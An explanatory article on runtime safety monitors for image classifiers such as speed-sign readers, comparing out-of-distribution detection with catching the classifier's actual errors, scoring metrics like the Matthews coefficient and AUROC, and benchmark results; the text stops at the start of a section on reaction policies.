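# Acting on a Safety Monitor's Alarm: When to Reject a Classifier's Output and How to Tell Whether Rejecting It Helped

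## What a runtime safety monitor does and what its alarm can trigger

A runtime safety monitor watches a machine-learning model while it runs and raises an alarm when it detects signs of trouble. The idea comes from fault tolerance, a branch of engineering in which engineers assume that parts will fail and add mechanisms to keep those failures from doing harm. An alarm has no effect by itself, so the system also needs a reaction policy, a rule that determines what it does when there is an alarm and when there is none. In the simplest case, an alarm leads to rejection, which means the system discards the model's output instead of acting on it.

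Engineers want such monitors because testing before release cannot settle whether a neural network is safe. A network learns from examples, so nobody has written down exactly what it should do in every case, and there are far too many possible camera images to check them all. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) add in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* that a network can give a wrong answer with high confidence, so its raw confidence score is a poor indicator of error.

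### A road-sign reader and its monitor

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes an autonomous system as a chain of four stages: sense, understand, decide and act. In a car that reads speed-limit signs, a camera does the sensing. A classifier, a model that assigns each image to one class from a fixed list, does the understanding by labelling the image "50 km/h". Planning software then decides on a speed, and the engine and brakes bring the car to that speed.

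The monitor runs alongside the classifier. It receives the same image, some of the classifier's intermediate values, or its final output, and returns either an alarm or no alarm. *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025) surveys such monitors and restricts the term to components that leave the classifier unchanged. A manufacturer can therefore add one without retraining the network or losing its certification.

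Cars already on sale show why a sign reader needs monitoring. Intelligent speed assist, mandatory on new cars in the European Union since July 2024 (Awan, 2026), gets the current limit from a camera, satellite navigation, map data or a combination of these. It shows the limit to the driver, and in some cars it also holds the car to that limit unless the driver overrides it. Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests* reports how the feature performed in three cars tested by the British organisation Thatcham Research. The weakest performer, an MG ZS, displayed the right limit over 91.3% of the distance driven, just above the 90% required for EU approval, but it was right at only 74.3% of changes in the limit. The two figures can differ this much because a long stretch under one limit adds many correct miles but only one change.

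All three cars sometimes displayed limits that are not legal in the UK, such as 15 and 100 mph. Thatcham warned that such readings could cause harsh braking or acceleration in a car with adaptive cruise control. A Belgian road-safety group found that Tesla's supervised self-driving system also often misreads speed limits, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026).

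### Why most monitors learn from the training data

A programmer can easily write a rule that rejects any speed limit the law does not allow, such as a reading of 100 mph on a British road. Traditional safety monitors consist of rules like this one. The monitor on a factory robot, for instance, can compare the robot's braking distance with the distance to the nearest obstacle, which a laser measures independently.

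No such rule catches a 30 sign that the classifier reads as 50, since both limits are legal. A laser can measure the distance to the sign but can't read the number on it. Image classification in general has the same problem. Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*, observe that usually no external sensor or conventional program can confirm or refute the classifier's answer. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, still see no straightforward alternative to neural networks for complex vision tasks. An up-to-date map can help check a speed limit, but most vision tasks have no comparable reference.

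Developers therefore tend to build the monitor from the data that trained the classifier. The monitor learns what normal inputs look like and raises an alarm when a new one does not fit. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) describes such a monitor as a one-class classifier, trained only on normal inputs because its builders have no collection of unsafe ones. For example, a road-sign monitor in *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (2025) compares each new image with the training images of the class that the classifier predicted. It uses the predicted class because the true one is not available while the car is driving.

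A safety monitor can check a network's input, its internal values or its output. One input monitor learns to rebuild pictures of known signs and raises an alarm when the rebuilt picture differs too much from the original. Monitors of internal values record the range of numbers that a layer of the network produces on the training images, then flag any image that produces numbers outside that range. Output monitors usually flag answers with low confidence. According to Schotschneider and colleagues, input checks catch obvious anomalies but are less effective on subtle ones, checks on internal values often need a lot of computing power, and output checks can miss errors because the network tends to be confidently wrong in unfamiliar situations. Monitoring also takes time. When Ferreira and colleagues ran one monitor of each type beside a small classifier, the monitor accounted for about 96%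 of the processing time per image.

### Inputs unlike the training data

These monitors mostly detect unfamiliar inputs. An input is in-distribution if it comes, statistically, from the same source as the training data, with the same kinds of sign photographed in the same range of conditions, and out-of-distribution otherwise. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a Chinese road sign in front of a car developed for the European market. A rare European sign that appears in only a few training images can cause similar trouble, even though the manufacturer meant the car to handle it.

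To test a monitor, researchers produce unfamiliar inputs on purpose. The 2021 benchmark by Ferreira and colleagues used five kinds:

- New classes, meaning signs that are not on the classifier's list. One test used a classifier that had learned 43 classes of German sign and showed it Belgian signs. On a truly new class the classifier cannot be right, because the right answer is not among its options.
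- Adversarial changes, which are small alterations that an attacker designs to make the classifier fail with high confidence.
- Distribution shift, where the signs are known but look different from before, for instance because of snow, fog or a change in brightness.
- Noise, where a minor sensor fault or some interference degrades the picture.
- Sensor anomalies, where a severe fault destroys the picture's meaning. A black frame is the plainest case, and any answer to it is a guess.

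A car can meet several of these on one drive. The road-sign recogniser in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) has 41 classes, and its test footage included known signs in unusual physical forms and boards that matched no class. The recogniser correctly labelled one of these unmatched boards, a large blue direction sign, "unknown" with 91% confidence.

Researchers disagree about how to classify some cases. Dario and colleagues classify adversarial images as errors on familiar data, partly because a person cannot see the alteration. They also use "out-of-distribution" only for inputs within the conditions the system was meant for, which would put the Chinese sign in a separate category.

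A deeper problem is that unfamiliarity comes in degrees. Guérin and colleagues took a network that sorted small photographs into ten classes with 93.7% accuracy and brightened the photographs step by step. Accuracy fell to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. It is hard to say at which step the photographs became out-of-distribution, so whoever builds the test has to choose a cut-off.

### Scoring the detector

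Once the tester has drawn that line, a monitor's record fits in a table with four cells, the confusion table. Suppose the car processes 1,000 images, of which 100 are out-of-distribution, with these invented results:

| | Out-of-distribution image | In-distribution image |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 80 (true positives) | 90 (false positives) |
| No alarm | 20 (false negatives) | 810 (true negatives) |

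Recall is the share of out-of-distribution images that set off the alarm, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of ordinary images that set it off, 90 of 900, or 10%. Precision is the share of alarms set off by out-of-distribution images, 80 of 170, or 47%.

More than half of these alarms are false, even with a false-positive rate of only 10%, because ordinary images outnumber unfamiliar ones nine to one. If only 10 images in 1,000 were out-of-distribution, the same recall and false-positive rate would give 8 correct alarms and 99 false ones, a precision of about 7%. A monitor that performs well on a test set with many unfamiliar images can therefore raise mostly false alarms on an ordinary road, where such images are rarer.

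Plain accuracy, the share of all images that the monitor handled correctly, misleads in the other direction, because this monitor scores 89%, while one that never raised an alarm would score 90%.

The Matthews correlation coefficient guards against that by using all four cells. With TP, FP, TN and FN for true and false positives and negatives, it is

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

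The coefficient runs from −1 for a monitor that is always wrong, through 0 for one no better than chance, to 1 for one that is always right. The monitor in the table gets 0.56, and the one that never raises an alarm gets 0 by convention. A monitor that raises too many alarms also scores poorly. In the test with German and Belgian signs, one of the monitors that Ferreira and colleagues tried reached a recall of 100% but also raised an alarm on 99% of the familiar signs, so its coefficient was only 0.03.

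All of these figures depend on a threshold. Most monitors compute a suspicion score and raise an alarm when it passes a set level, so raising that level reduces false alarms but increases missed problems. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the scores rank the images without requiring a choice of threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen out-of-distribution image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. If two unfamiliar images score 0.9 and 0.4, and three ordinary ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the unfamiliar image has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random scores would give about 0.5. AUROC is therefore useful for comparing monitors, but a car on the road has to run at one threshold, and a good AUROC does not show that the chosen threshold is a good one.

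### The simplest reaction policy

Under the policy in the 2021 benchmark, the system discards the classifier's answer if the monitor raises an alarm and otherwise accepts it. In the car, the planning software treats the reading "50" as the limit unless an alarm stops the reading from reaching it.

If the monitor misses an error, a wrong speed limit reaches the brakes and engine, while a false alarm makes the car discard a correct reading. The policy also doesn't specify a fallback, which is what the car should use in place of a rejected reading. The fallback might be the last accepted limit, a value from the map or a request for the driver to take over. More detailed policies choose among such options, but the survey by Ferreira and colleagues found that the usual alert is a basic flag and that few researchers investigate what should follow it.

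Suppose snow half covers a 50 sign, the monitor raises an alarm and the car discards the reading. We can ask whether the detection was right (the picture really was unlike the training data), whether the rejected output was wrong, and whether rejecting it left the car better off than accepting it would have. A correct detection does not settle the other two questions, because the classifier may still have read the sign correctly, and even a wrong reading may have been closer to the true limit than whatever the car used instead.

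## Defining a correct detection and a correct rejection

A correct detection can still make the car discard a correct reading, so Ferreira and colleagues scored each monitor in their 2021 benchmark twice. Specific correctness measures how well the monitor does its own task, which here is telling out-of-distribution images from familiar ones. Overall correctness measures whether the monitor rejects the classifier's wrong answers and accepts its right ones. To compute both scores, a tester has to know where each image came from and what it shows, which is information a car on the road doesn't have.

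### The eight cases

There are eight combinations, depending on whether the image is in-distribution or out-of-distribution, whether the monitor raises an alarm, and whether the classifier is right. The specific column below uses the same terms as the earlier confusion table. In the overall column, a true positive is the rejection of a wrong answer.

| Image | Monitor | Classifier | Specific verdict | Overall verdict |
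|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | Alarm | Right | False positive | False positive |
| In-distribution | Alarm | Wrong | False positive | True positive |
| In-distribution | No alarm | Right | True negative | True negative |
| In-distribution | No alarm | Wrong | True negative | False negative |
| Out-of-distribution | Alarm | Right | True positive | False positive |
| Out-of-distribution | Alarm | Wrong | True positive | True positive |
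| Out-of-distribution | No alarm | Right | False negative | True negative |
| Out-of-distribution | No alarm | Wrong | False negative | False negative |

The two verdicts differ in the four rows where the classifier gets a familiar image wrong or an unfamiliar one right, regardless of the monitor's output.

Suppose the classifier reads a clean, well-lit 30 sign as 50. An alarm would be a detection mistake, because the picture closely resembles the training pictures, but it would keep the wrong limit from reaching the planning software. If there is no alarm, the detector is correct and the car still gets the wrong limit. This second case is the most dangerous of the four disagreements, because a test of detection alone counts it as a success.

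Suppose the classifier correctly reads a 50 sign through heavy snow. An alarm is a correct detection, but it makes the car discard a correct reading. If the monitor misses the detection, the car keeps the right speed limit.

Some familiar images are also ambiguous. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) found that classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, were much less certain about photographs containing several kinds of object than about others in the collection. A monitor that flags low confidence will therefore raise alarms on these photographs. Specific scoring counts all of those alarms as false, including the ones that stop a wrong label.

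### The exception for new classes

Ferreira and colleagues make one exception to the table. When an image shows a class that the classifier was never trained on, they count an alarm as a true positive and a missing alarm as a false negative, whatever the classifier answered, because they consider it unsafe to let a classifier handle such a class.

Taken strictly, the exception has no effect, because a classifier trained to recognize 43 German signs cannot correctly classify a sign outside that list. New-class images therefore fall only in the two rows for out-of-distribution images with wrong answers, where an alarm already counts as a true positive and a missing alarm as a false negative.

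A classifier can be right about an input from a "new class" if the tester uses that term loosely. For instance, Belgium and Germany both use the octagonal stop sign, so a classifier trained on German signs can label a Belgian stop sign correctly. If the tester treats all Belgian signs as new, rejecting that correct label counts as a success. The recogniser in *Beyond Benchmarks* could also be right about a board that matched none of its sign classes, because it could answer "unknown".

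A new variety of a known class causes the same difficulty. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) imagine a classifier that separates apes from bears and then sees a kind of ape that was absent from its training images. The right answer is still "ape", so they keep such cases separate from new classes. A tester who wants to apply the exception safely has to do the same.

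### Model scope

Guérin and colleagues leave familiarity out of the definition altogether. They define the scope of a model as the set of inputs on which it is correct:

D_f = {x ∈ X | f(x) = Ω(x)}

Here X is the set of all possible inputs, f(x) is the model's answer to the input x, and Ω(x) is the right answer. The perfect monitor accepts every input in X for which f(x) = Ω(x) and rejects the rest. For the eight cases, this means keeping the overall column and dropping the specific one.

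A model scope is specific to one model. If engineers retrain the network, it will probably make different mistakes, so a perfect monitor would have to reject different images. A perfect out-of-distribution detector depends only on the training data, so it would reject the same images whichever network it monitored.

This definition is based on the monitor's purpose, which is to stop wrong answers before the rest of the system acts on them. Guérin and colleagues regard out-of-distribution detection as a proxy for that goal, based on the belief that a network classifies images correctly if they resemble its training data and incorrectly if they don't. But networks get many unfamiliar images right and some familiar ones wrong, including images they were trained on. One network in the study misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and a perfect out-of-distribution detector would accept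 all 127.

It is also harder to define which inputs are out-of-distribution (the proxy) than which answers are wrong (the goal). The paper cites a mathematical finding that, for data with as many dimensions as an image, new examples almost never lie between the training examples. Even an ordinary test image therefore falls outside the region enclosed by the training images, and only the training images themselves are indisputably in-distribution. Asking people to pick out the strange images doesn't solve this, since what is hard for a person may be easy for a network. Anyone with a labelled data set can find the wrong answers by running the model and comparing its answers with the labels.

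Other researchers came to similar conclusions. Jaeger and colleagues observe that most work on out-of-distribution detection states that it aims to catch a classifier's failures, but tests monitors against an "outlier" label that doesn't depend on the classifier. Such a test rewards a monitor for accepting a familiar image that the classifier got wrong. Jaeger and colleagues accept the outlier label when there is no classification task, as in a search for anomalies in unlabelled data. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) keeps the word "in-distribution" but restricts it to images on which the model's prediction meets human expectations. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to set alarm thresholds, adopts the model-scope definition outright.

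Whether an output is correct is less clear-cut when a model does more than pick a label. Dario and colleagues worked with a network that draws a box around the runway in a picture taken during landing. They divided the area shared by the predicted and true boxes by the total area the two cover, and required a result of 0.7 for a correct detection, where most applications require 0.5. Using 0.5 would put more images inside the model scope without any change to the network. So model scope can also depend on a cut-off, but this one sets how accurate the answer must be, and engineers can work it out from the needs of the landing system.

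### The case for the proxy

A monitor on the road has no access to the right answer. Dario and colleagues call the definition of model scope "purely theoretical", because drawing its boundary would require both the right answer and the model's answer for every possible input. Builders also cannot label future errors in advance, and a well-trained network makes very few errors on its training data. A monitor can estimate how unfamiliar an image is without the right answer, the model's scope or labeled errors.

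Guérin and colleagues answer that their definition is a way of scoring monitors and doesn't restrict how they are built. Researchers can take a monitor designed to detect unfamiliar images and score it, unmodified, on the classifier's errors. This seems right, and it removes most of the objection. The proxy still saves labour, since a tester can add thousands of strange photographs to a detection test without working out the correct label for each one.

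A more serious defence is that a right answer on a strange input may be luck. Suppose a camera fault turns frames black, the classifier answers "50" to every black frame, and 5% of the signs on the route are 50 signs. The classifier is then right on 5% of the black frames, and overall scoring counts rejecting any of those correct answers as a mistake, even though an engineer would not want the car to act on them. The exception that Ferreira and colleagues make for new classes would be more useful here, but they do not extend it to images in which a sensor fault has left no usable information.

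A network can also be right for a bad reason, for instance because it has learned to recognise the background instead of the sign. Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* that accuracy on test images does not reveal this. They use "model scope" in a stricter sense. Their network locates the corners of a runway, and an image is in scope only if the network's internal values contain the runway features its answers normally rely on.

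To check for those features, they broke the internal values down into 512 recurring patterns. They classed the half that appeared most evenly across pictures from four sources as content and the other half as style. A monitor that looked for about 34 of the patterns, most of them content, separated in-scope from out-of-scope images with an AUROC of 0.96. But the test was easy, because every out-of-scope image was a crop with all the runway's corners outside the frame. The result shows that the monitor can detect a missing runway, but not that it can distinguish a well-founded answer from a lucky one.

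Engineers may also want to reject some right answers on principle. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) mentions a definition of out-of-distribution inputs that covers those to which a model should not generalise as well as those to which it cannot. For example, a manufacturer might decide that a European car should never act on its reading of a Chinese sign. Dario and colleagues similarly exclude correctly classified images from the model scope if they fall outside the conditions the system was designed for, since such images should not reach the model.

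For milder changes, users often prefer a correct answer to a warning. Li and colleagues give the examples of noisy images and scans from a different hospital. Improving detection can also make correct answers rarer. When they trained a network to be unsure about unrelated images, it became better at detecting most new classes, but its accuracy on altered images of known classes fell by more than 10%.

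Dario and colleagues combine both approaches. They put a familiarity check before the model as a precaution and a second monitor after it that looks for signs of error in the model's internal values. They score both by whether the model was wrong. This answers the practical objections to model scope, but the score still counts a lucky answer as correct.

### A perfect detector on 1,000 images

The two scores can diverge widely. In an invented example, a classifier processes 1,000 images, and a perfect out-of-distribution detector rejects every unfamiliar image and no others.

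| | Classifier right | Classifier wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, all accepted | 760 | 40 | 800 |
| Out-of-distribution, all rejected | 100 | 100 | 200 |

As a detector, this monitor has a precision, a recall and a Matthews coefficient of 1. Its overall scores are much lower. Only 100 of its 200 rejections removed a wrong answer, so its overall precision is 0.50. The classifier made 140 errors and the monitor stopped 100 of them, a recall of 0.71. The overall Matthews coefficient is

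(100 × 760 − 100 × 40) / √(200 × 140 × 860 × 800) ≈ 0.52.

The monitor still raises the accuracy of the accepted answers from 86% (860 of 1,000) to 95% (760 of 800). It rejects 100 wrong answers, but also 100 right ones. Better detection cannot reduce the 40 remaining errors, because the detection is already perfect.

By contrast, a monitor that reacts to signs of error might reject 90 wrong answers and 10 right ones on unfamiliar images, and 30 wrong and 10 right on familiar images. It misses half of the unfamiliar images, and its Matthews coefficient as a detector is only 0.52. A tester who looked at detection alone would wrongly pass over this monitor, whose overall coefficient is 0.83 because it stops 120 of the 140 errors and loses only 20 right answers.

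If all 200 unfamiliar images showed new classes, the classifier would get every one wrong, and the perfect detector's overall precision would rise to 1 and its coefficient to 0.89. Detection is therefore a much better stand-in for overall correctness in tests with new classes than in tests with snow or fog.

Some recent scoring methods leave out the correct answers that a detector discards. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, count every accepted out-of-distribution input as a failure, which extends the exception for new classes to all such inputs. Under their definitions, the perfect detector in the example has a precision and a recall of 0.95, and the 100 correct answers it discarded do not affect either figure. This is harmless when the unfamiliar images belong to new classes, such as handwritten digits shown to a classifier of everyday objects. But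 it also treats the classifier's reading of a snow-covered sign as worthless, even when that reading is correct.

Blind guessing among 43 classes would get only about 5 of the 200 unfamiliar images right, so it would explain few of the 100 correct readings lost to rejection. But given only that an image is unfamiliar, the reading has an even chance of being right. Whether the car should use it depends on how much harm a wrong reading would do and what the car would use instead.

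### Why a correct rejection may not help

Ferreira and colleagues describe a correct overall decision as one that benefited the system. Their eight cases do not establish that benefit, because none of them includes what the system did after the rejection.

Suppose a car leaves a 100 km/h road and passes a 50 sign at the edge of a village. The classifier reads the sign as 60 and the monitor rejects the reading. The rejection is correct because the reading is wrong. If the fallback is the last accepted limit, the car uses 100, which is worse than 60. If the fallback is an up-to-date map, the car uses 50, so the same rejection helps. With that map, even mistakenly rejecting a correct reading of 50 is harmless, because the map gives the same limit.

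The wrong output may also have been harmless. In traffic moving at 30 km/h, the car drives the same way whether it reads the speed limit as 50 or 60, but a fallback that brakes suddenly could cause a collision. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car that fails to detect a pedestrian on the sidewalk, an error less hazardous than many others. The paper therefore evaluates a monitor by comparing the system's safety with and without it.

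Even errors in an important quantity often cause no failure. In one simulated task, *Not All Errors Matter* (2026) added random error to a quantity that an agent needed to head for the right goal. Of 240 runs with the same level of error, 197 succeeded, 35 ended in a hazard and 8 ran out of time. The outcome depended on whether the error changed the agent's belief when it had to choose. A monitor that stopped the agent at every error in that quantity would have prevented the 35 accidents but interrupted many of the 197 successful runs.

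## Testing whether good detection gives good rejections

Researchers can compare how well a monitor detects unfamiliar images with how well it catches the classifier's errors by running it on labelled images and scoring the same alarms on both tasks. The early experiments used small images and a few monitors. Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 cover newer networks and about twenty monitors each, and they support the main early finding that a monitor that is good at detecting unfamiliar images can be poor at detecting errors.

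### The 2021 benchmark

Ferreira and colleagues monitored LeNet, a simple network with about 100,000 parameters. One version classified German traffic signs, and another classified CIFAR-10, small photographs in ten everyday classes such as dogs and cars. Each of the 79 test sets mixed familiar images with one kind of unfamiliar image. The monitors were ALOOC, which rebuilds the input; Outside-the-Box, which checks the network's internal values; and ODIN, which checks a rescaled confidence score.

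The three monitors were little better than chance at detection. On new classes, their Matthews coefficients ranged from 0.01 to 0.23. Results on altered images were erratic. With German signs, for example, ALOOC scored 0.81 in heavy snow and −0.28 in heavy fog. Across all the test sets, no monitor was significantly better than the others.

Ferreira and colleagues then checked how each monitor affected the whole system on familiar images. Here they used the Matthews coefficient to score the system's labels instead of the alarms.

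| System | German signs | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 0.96 | 0.74 |
| With ALOOC | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| With Outside-the-Box | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| With ODIN | 0.50 | 0.64 |

Every monitor made the system worse, even at the best settings tested, because false alarms rejected so many correct labels. But the comparison leaves out unfamiliar images, where a monitor has the most errors to catch, so it measures the monitors' harm better than their benefit.

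The size of the drop also depends on how a tester scores rejected answers. Suppose a classifier is right on 960 of 1,000 familiar signs, and a monitor rejects 180 right answers and 20 wrong ones. If every rejected answer counts as an error, accuracy falls from 96% to 78%. If only accepted answers count, it rises to 97.5% (780 of 800). Under the first rule, even a perfect monitor could not raise accuracy, because rejecting a wrong answer still leaves an error.

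The thresholds are another weak point. ALOOC's original paper gave none, so Ferreira and colleagues used each class's average rebuilding error in training. Any familiar image with an above-average error then sets off an alarm, so a high false-alarm rate is almost certain. ODIN's inventors had used unfamiliar images to tune it. Ferreira and colleagues thought this unrealistic and tuned all three monitors on familiar images alone, which they say drastically lowered performance. They also name the small network as a limitation.

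Some individual entries also look odd. For rotated photographs, ALOOC has no false positives and a recall of 0.71 but a coefficient of 0, when those rates would normally give one well above 0. The benchmark is good evidence that a poorly tuned monitor can do harm, but weak evidence about what a well-tuned one can achieve.

### What a perfect detector would miss

Guérin and colleagues avoided the tuning problem by simulating a detector that makes no mistakes. A tester knows which images are unfamiliar, so a program can reject exactly those and accept the rest. Any model errors that still get through do so because the monitor targets unfamiliar images, not because it was badly built.

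They started from three image collections: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). They paired each collection with nine sets of unfamiliar images: three with new classes, three with changes such as blur, and three with adversarial attacks. With two networks, a DenseNet and a ResNet, the 27 sets gave 54 cases.

On new classes, every rejection by the perfect detector stopped a wrong answer. Its median recall of model errors was still below 0.93, so in a typical case it missed more than 7% of the errors, all of them on familiar images. Recall was even lower for altered images and attacks, where the detector also rejected many right answers.

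The 0.93 depends on the mix of images in the test. If U images show new classes, F images are familiar, and the network gets a share e of the familiar ones wrong, the perfect detector's recall of errors is

U / (U + eF).

With 10,000 familiar images, 10,000 new-class images and an error rate of 7.5% on the familiar ones, a perfect detector would catch 10,000 of the 10,750 errors, or 0.93. With only 1,000 new-class images, it would catch 1,000 of 1,750, or 0.57. Unfamiliar images are rarer on an ordinary road than in these test sets, so a perfect detector would probably catch a smaller share of the errors there.

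### The best detector is often not the best error-catcher

Even if detection is an imperfect goal, detection scores might still be useful for choosing between monitors. Guérin and colleagues tested this by comparing six monitors in pairs across the 54 cases, once for detection and once for model errors. They used a Wilcoxon test, which checks whether one monitor is ahead more consistently than chance would likely explain.

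The two sets of comparisons gave different results. Outside-the-Box clearly caught the largest share of model errors, but it did not stand out in the same way at detection. The benefit of ReAct, which clips unusually large internal values before another method computes its score, was also clearer in the test of catching errors.

These comparisons have limits too. Five of the six monitors ran at the threshold that best balanced precision and recall, which a developer could not find without labelled examples of what the monitor should reject. The sixth, Outside-the-Box, has no threshold to set. The 54 cases are also not independent, because they share three image collections and two network designs.

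A larger study, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, reached a similar result. It ranked 22 scores separately on a classifier's errors and on unfamiliar images at three levels of difference from the training data. For errors on familiar images, scores based on the classifier's output probabilities ranked highest with both main types of network.

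For unfamiliar images, the best detection methods depended on the network and on how much the images differed from the training images. With a convolutional network, an older but still common vision design, methods that use the raw class scores did best on the images most similar to the training images, and methods that use distances between internal values did best as the images became more different. With vision transformers, a newer design, methods that try to reconstruct the internal values were among the best at every level of difference. The image collections were small or medium-sized, so the same methods may not be best on larger ones.

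### Plain confidence is hard to beat

The simplest score for catching a classifier's errors is the highest probability it gives to any class. In 2022, Jaeger and colleagues compared this score with methods from several research fields, on failures that ranged from corrupted images to new classes. They found it the best overall, even though networks can give high probabilities to wrong classes.

*A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) repeated the comparison with 19 existing methods on ImageNet. The test images were corrupted images, unusual photographs or pictures in other styles, but all showed known classes, so a right answer always existed. Here AUROC measures how well each method ranks right answers above wrong ones.

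| Method | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain confidence | 0.854 | 0.853 | 0.832 |
| TrustScore | 0.826 | 0.836 | 0.807 |
| ViM | 0.707 | 0.776 | 0.754 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.423 | 0.807 | 0.776 |

TrustScore was designed to catch errors, while ViM and Mahalanobis distance were designed to catch unfamiliar inputs. On the first network, Mahalanobis distance did worse than chance. No method that works without plain confidence beat it on these three networks. On CIFAR-100, though, a method based on the distance to the boundary between classes did beat confidence, scoring 0.801 against 0.792.

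Shin and Kim's explanation is that these detectors mostly measure how well an image fits one class and not the others, which the confidence score already reflects. In one test, they measured the distance from an image's internal values to those of its predicted class instead of the whole training set. This raised AUROC by 5.6 percentage points when the distance score was used alone, but by only about 0.2 points when it was combined with confidence.

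CANARY, the paper's own method, therefore removes the main directions in which the internal values vary and measures how unusual the remainder is for the predicted class. It then adds the result to the confidence score. By the paper's main measure, CANARY matched or beat plain confidence in 382 of 385 combinations of network and test set. The gains were small, from 0.854 to 0.855 on the first network in the table and from 0.832 to 0.841 on the last. CANARY cannot catch an image that looks entirely typical of the wrong class.

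CANARY learns only from training images that the classifier gets right. A few misclassified training images can greatly widen the range of internal values that Outside-the-Box accepts. Guérin and colleagues had tested the effect of leaving such images out, with no other change, and average recall of model errors rose from 0.75 to 0.77. Precision still rounded to 0.68, although the statistical test detected a slight loss. Leaving the images out takes almost no extra work, since the developer already has the labels.

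### Using familiarity as a second check

Detectors of unfamiliar images may still be useful alongside the classifier's confidence. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li and colleagues used a system that accepted an answer only if the image's familiarity score and the classifier's confidence score each passed its own threshold. They measured the error rate among accepted answers, averaged over every share of familiar images the system could accept, and counted every accepted unfamiliar image as an error.

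On ImageNet, adding Mahalanobis distance to confidence lowered this average from 9.8% to 7.7% when the unfamiliar images were very different from the training data, but only from 24.1% to 22.6% when they resembled it.

Part of that gain comes from the measure, which picks the best pair of thresholds using the test labels, so adding a second score can never make the result worse. Li and colleagues also ran a fairer test on CIFAR-100, choosing the thresholds on a separate set of images. On a 100-point scale that balances precision and recall, the two scores together got 26.0 and the better single score got 24.9.

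Training can improve a model's ability to detect both unfamiliar inputs and its own errors, or improve one and worsen the other. *Towards Efficient and General-Purpose Few-Shot Misclassification Detection for Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a method for catching the errors of models that match images with text. The method also raised the average AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images, but by only 0.64 points. When Li and colleagues trained a network with CutMix, which pastes patches of one training image into another, it became better at flagging handwritten digits as unfamiliar but worse at ranking its own errors.

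### How to run the test

A developer who wants to know whether a monitor's rejections help can follow a procedure based on these experiments:

1. Collect labelled images, both familiar and unfamiliar, in roughly the proportions that the system will meet. Keep the familiar images that the model gets wrong.
2. Set every threshold on separate images before the test begins.
3. Run the model and the monitor once. For each image, note whether it is unfamiliar, whether the monitor raised an alarm and whether the model was right, then score the same alarms both ways.
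4. Compare the result with no monitor. Report the error rate among accepted answers and the share of right answers lost, so that the verdict does not depend on how a cancelled answer counts.
5. Compare it with a random monitor and with plain confidence, each set to reject the same share of images.
6. Repeat the test with several kinds of unfamiliar image, and report each kind separately.

Jaeger and colleagues would change the first step. When they test on new classes, they remove the familiar images that the model gets wrong, so the score measures only the detection of new classes. This is reasonable for studying that one ability, but a developer then needs a second test for errors on familiar images.

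The last step matters because a method that works on one kind of unfamiliar image may not work on another. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li and colleagues chose the internal features that best separated one set of unfamiliar images from ImageNet. With those features, Mahalanobis distance worked better on that set but worse on others.

Testers often skip the comparison with a random monitor, although it needs no extra experiment. A monitor that rejects 20% of images at random stops, on average, 20% of the wrong answers and discards 20% of the right ones. The runway-detection results of Dario and colleagues show why this comparison is useful. Their network was wrong on 20.2% of 2,212 ordinary test images. The last column below is that error rate multiplied by the share of images each monitor rejected, and all figures are percentages of the 2,212 images.

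| Monitor | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers rejected | Wrong answers a lottery would reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check of the aircraft's position and angle | 15.9% | 4.6% | 4.1% |
| Check of image properties such as brightness | 15.0% | 4.1% | 3.9% |
| Check of the network's internal values | 6.6% | 4.0% | 2.1% |

The three monitors stopped similar numbers of wrong answers, but they differed in how much they improved on random rejection. The brightness check, the out-of-distribution detector of the three, stopped only about five more errors than random rejection would have. The check of internal values stopped nearly twice as many errors as random rejection would have.

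The brightness check rejected far more images when they were corrupted. Under heavy noise, the network was wrong on 82% of the images, and the check rejected all of them, which stopped every error but also discarded the 18% of answers that were right. In medium fog, it rejected 79% of the images, but only 25% of the rejected answers were wrong, compared with 26% of all answers. The check correctly flagged foggy images as unusual, but this did not help identify which ones the network would get wrong.

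## Choosing what the system does when the alarm sounds

A car that rejects a speed-limit reading still has to drive at some speed, so its reaction policy must specify what the car does next. Reactions range from recording the alarm to stopping the car. More drastic reactions can usually prevent more harm, but they give false alarms worse consequences.

### Recording the alarm or warning someone

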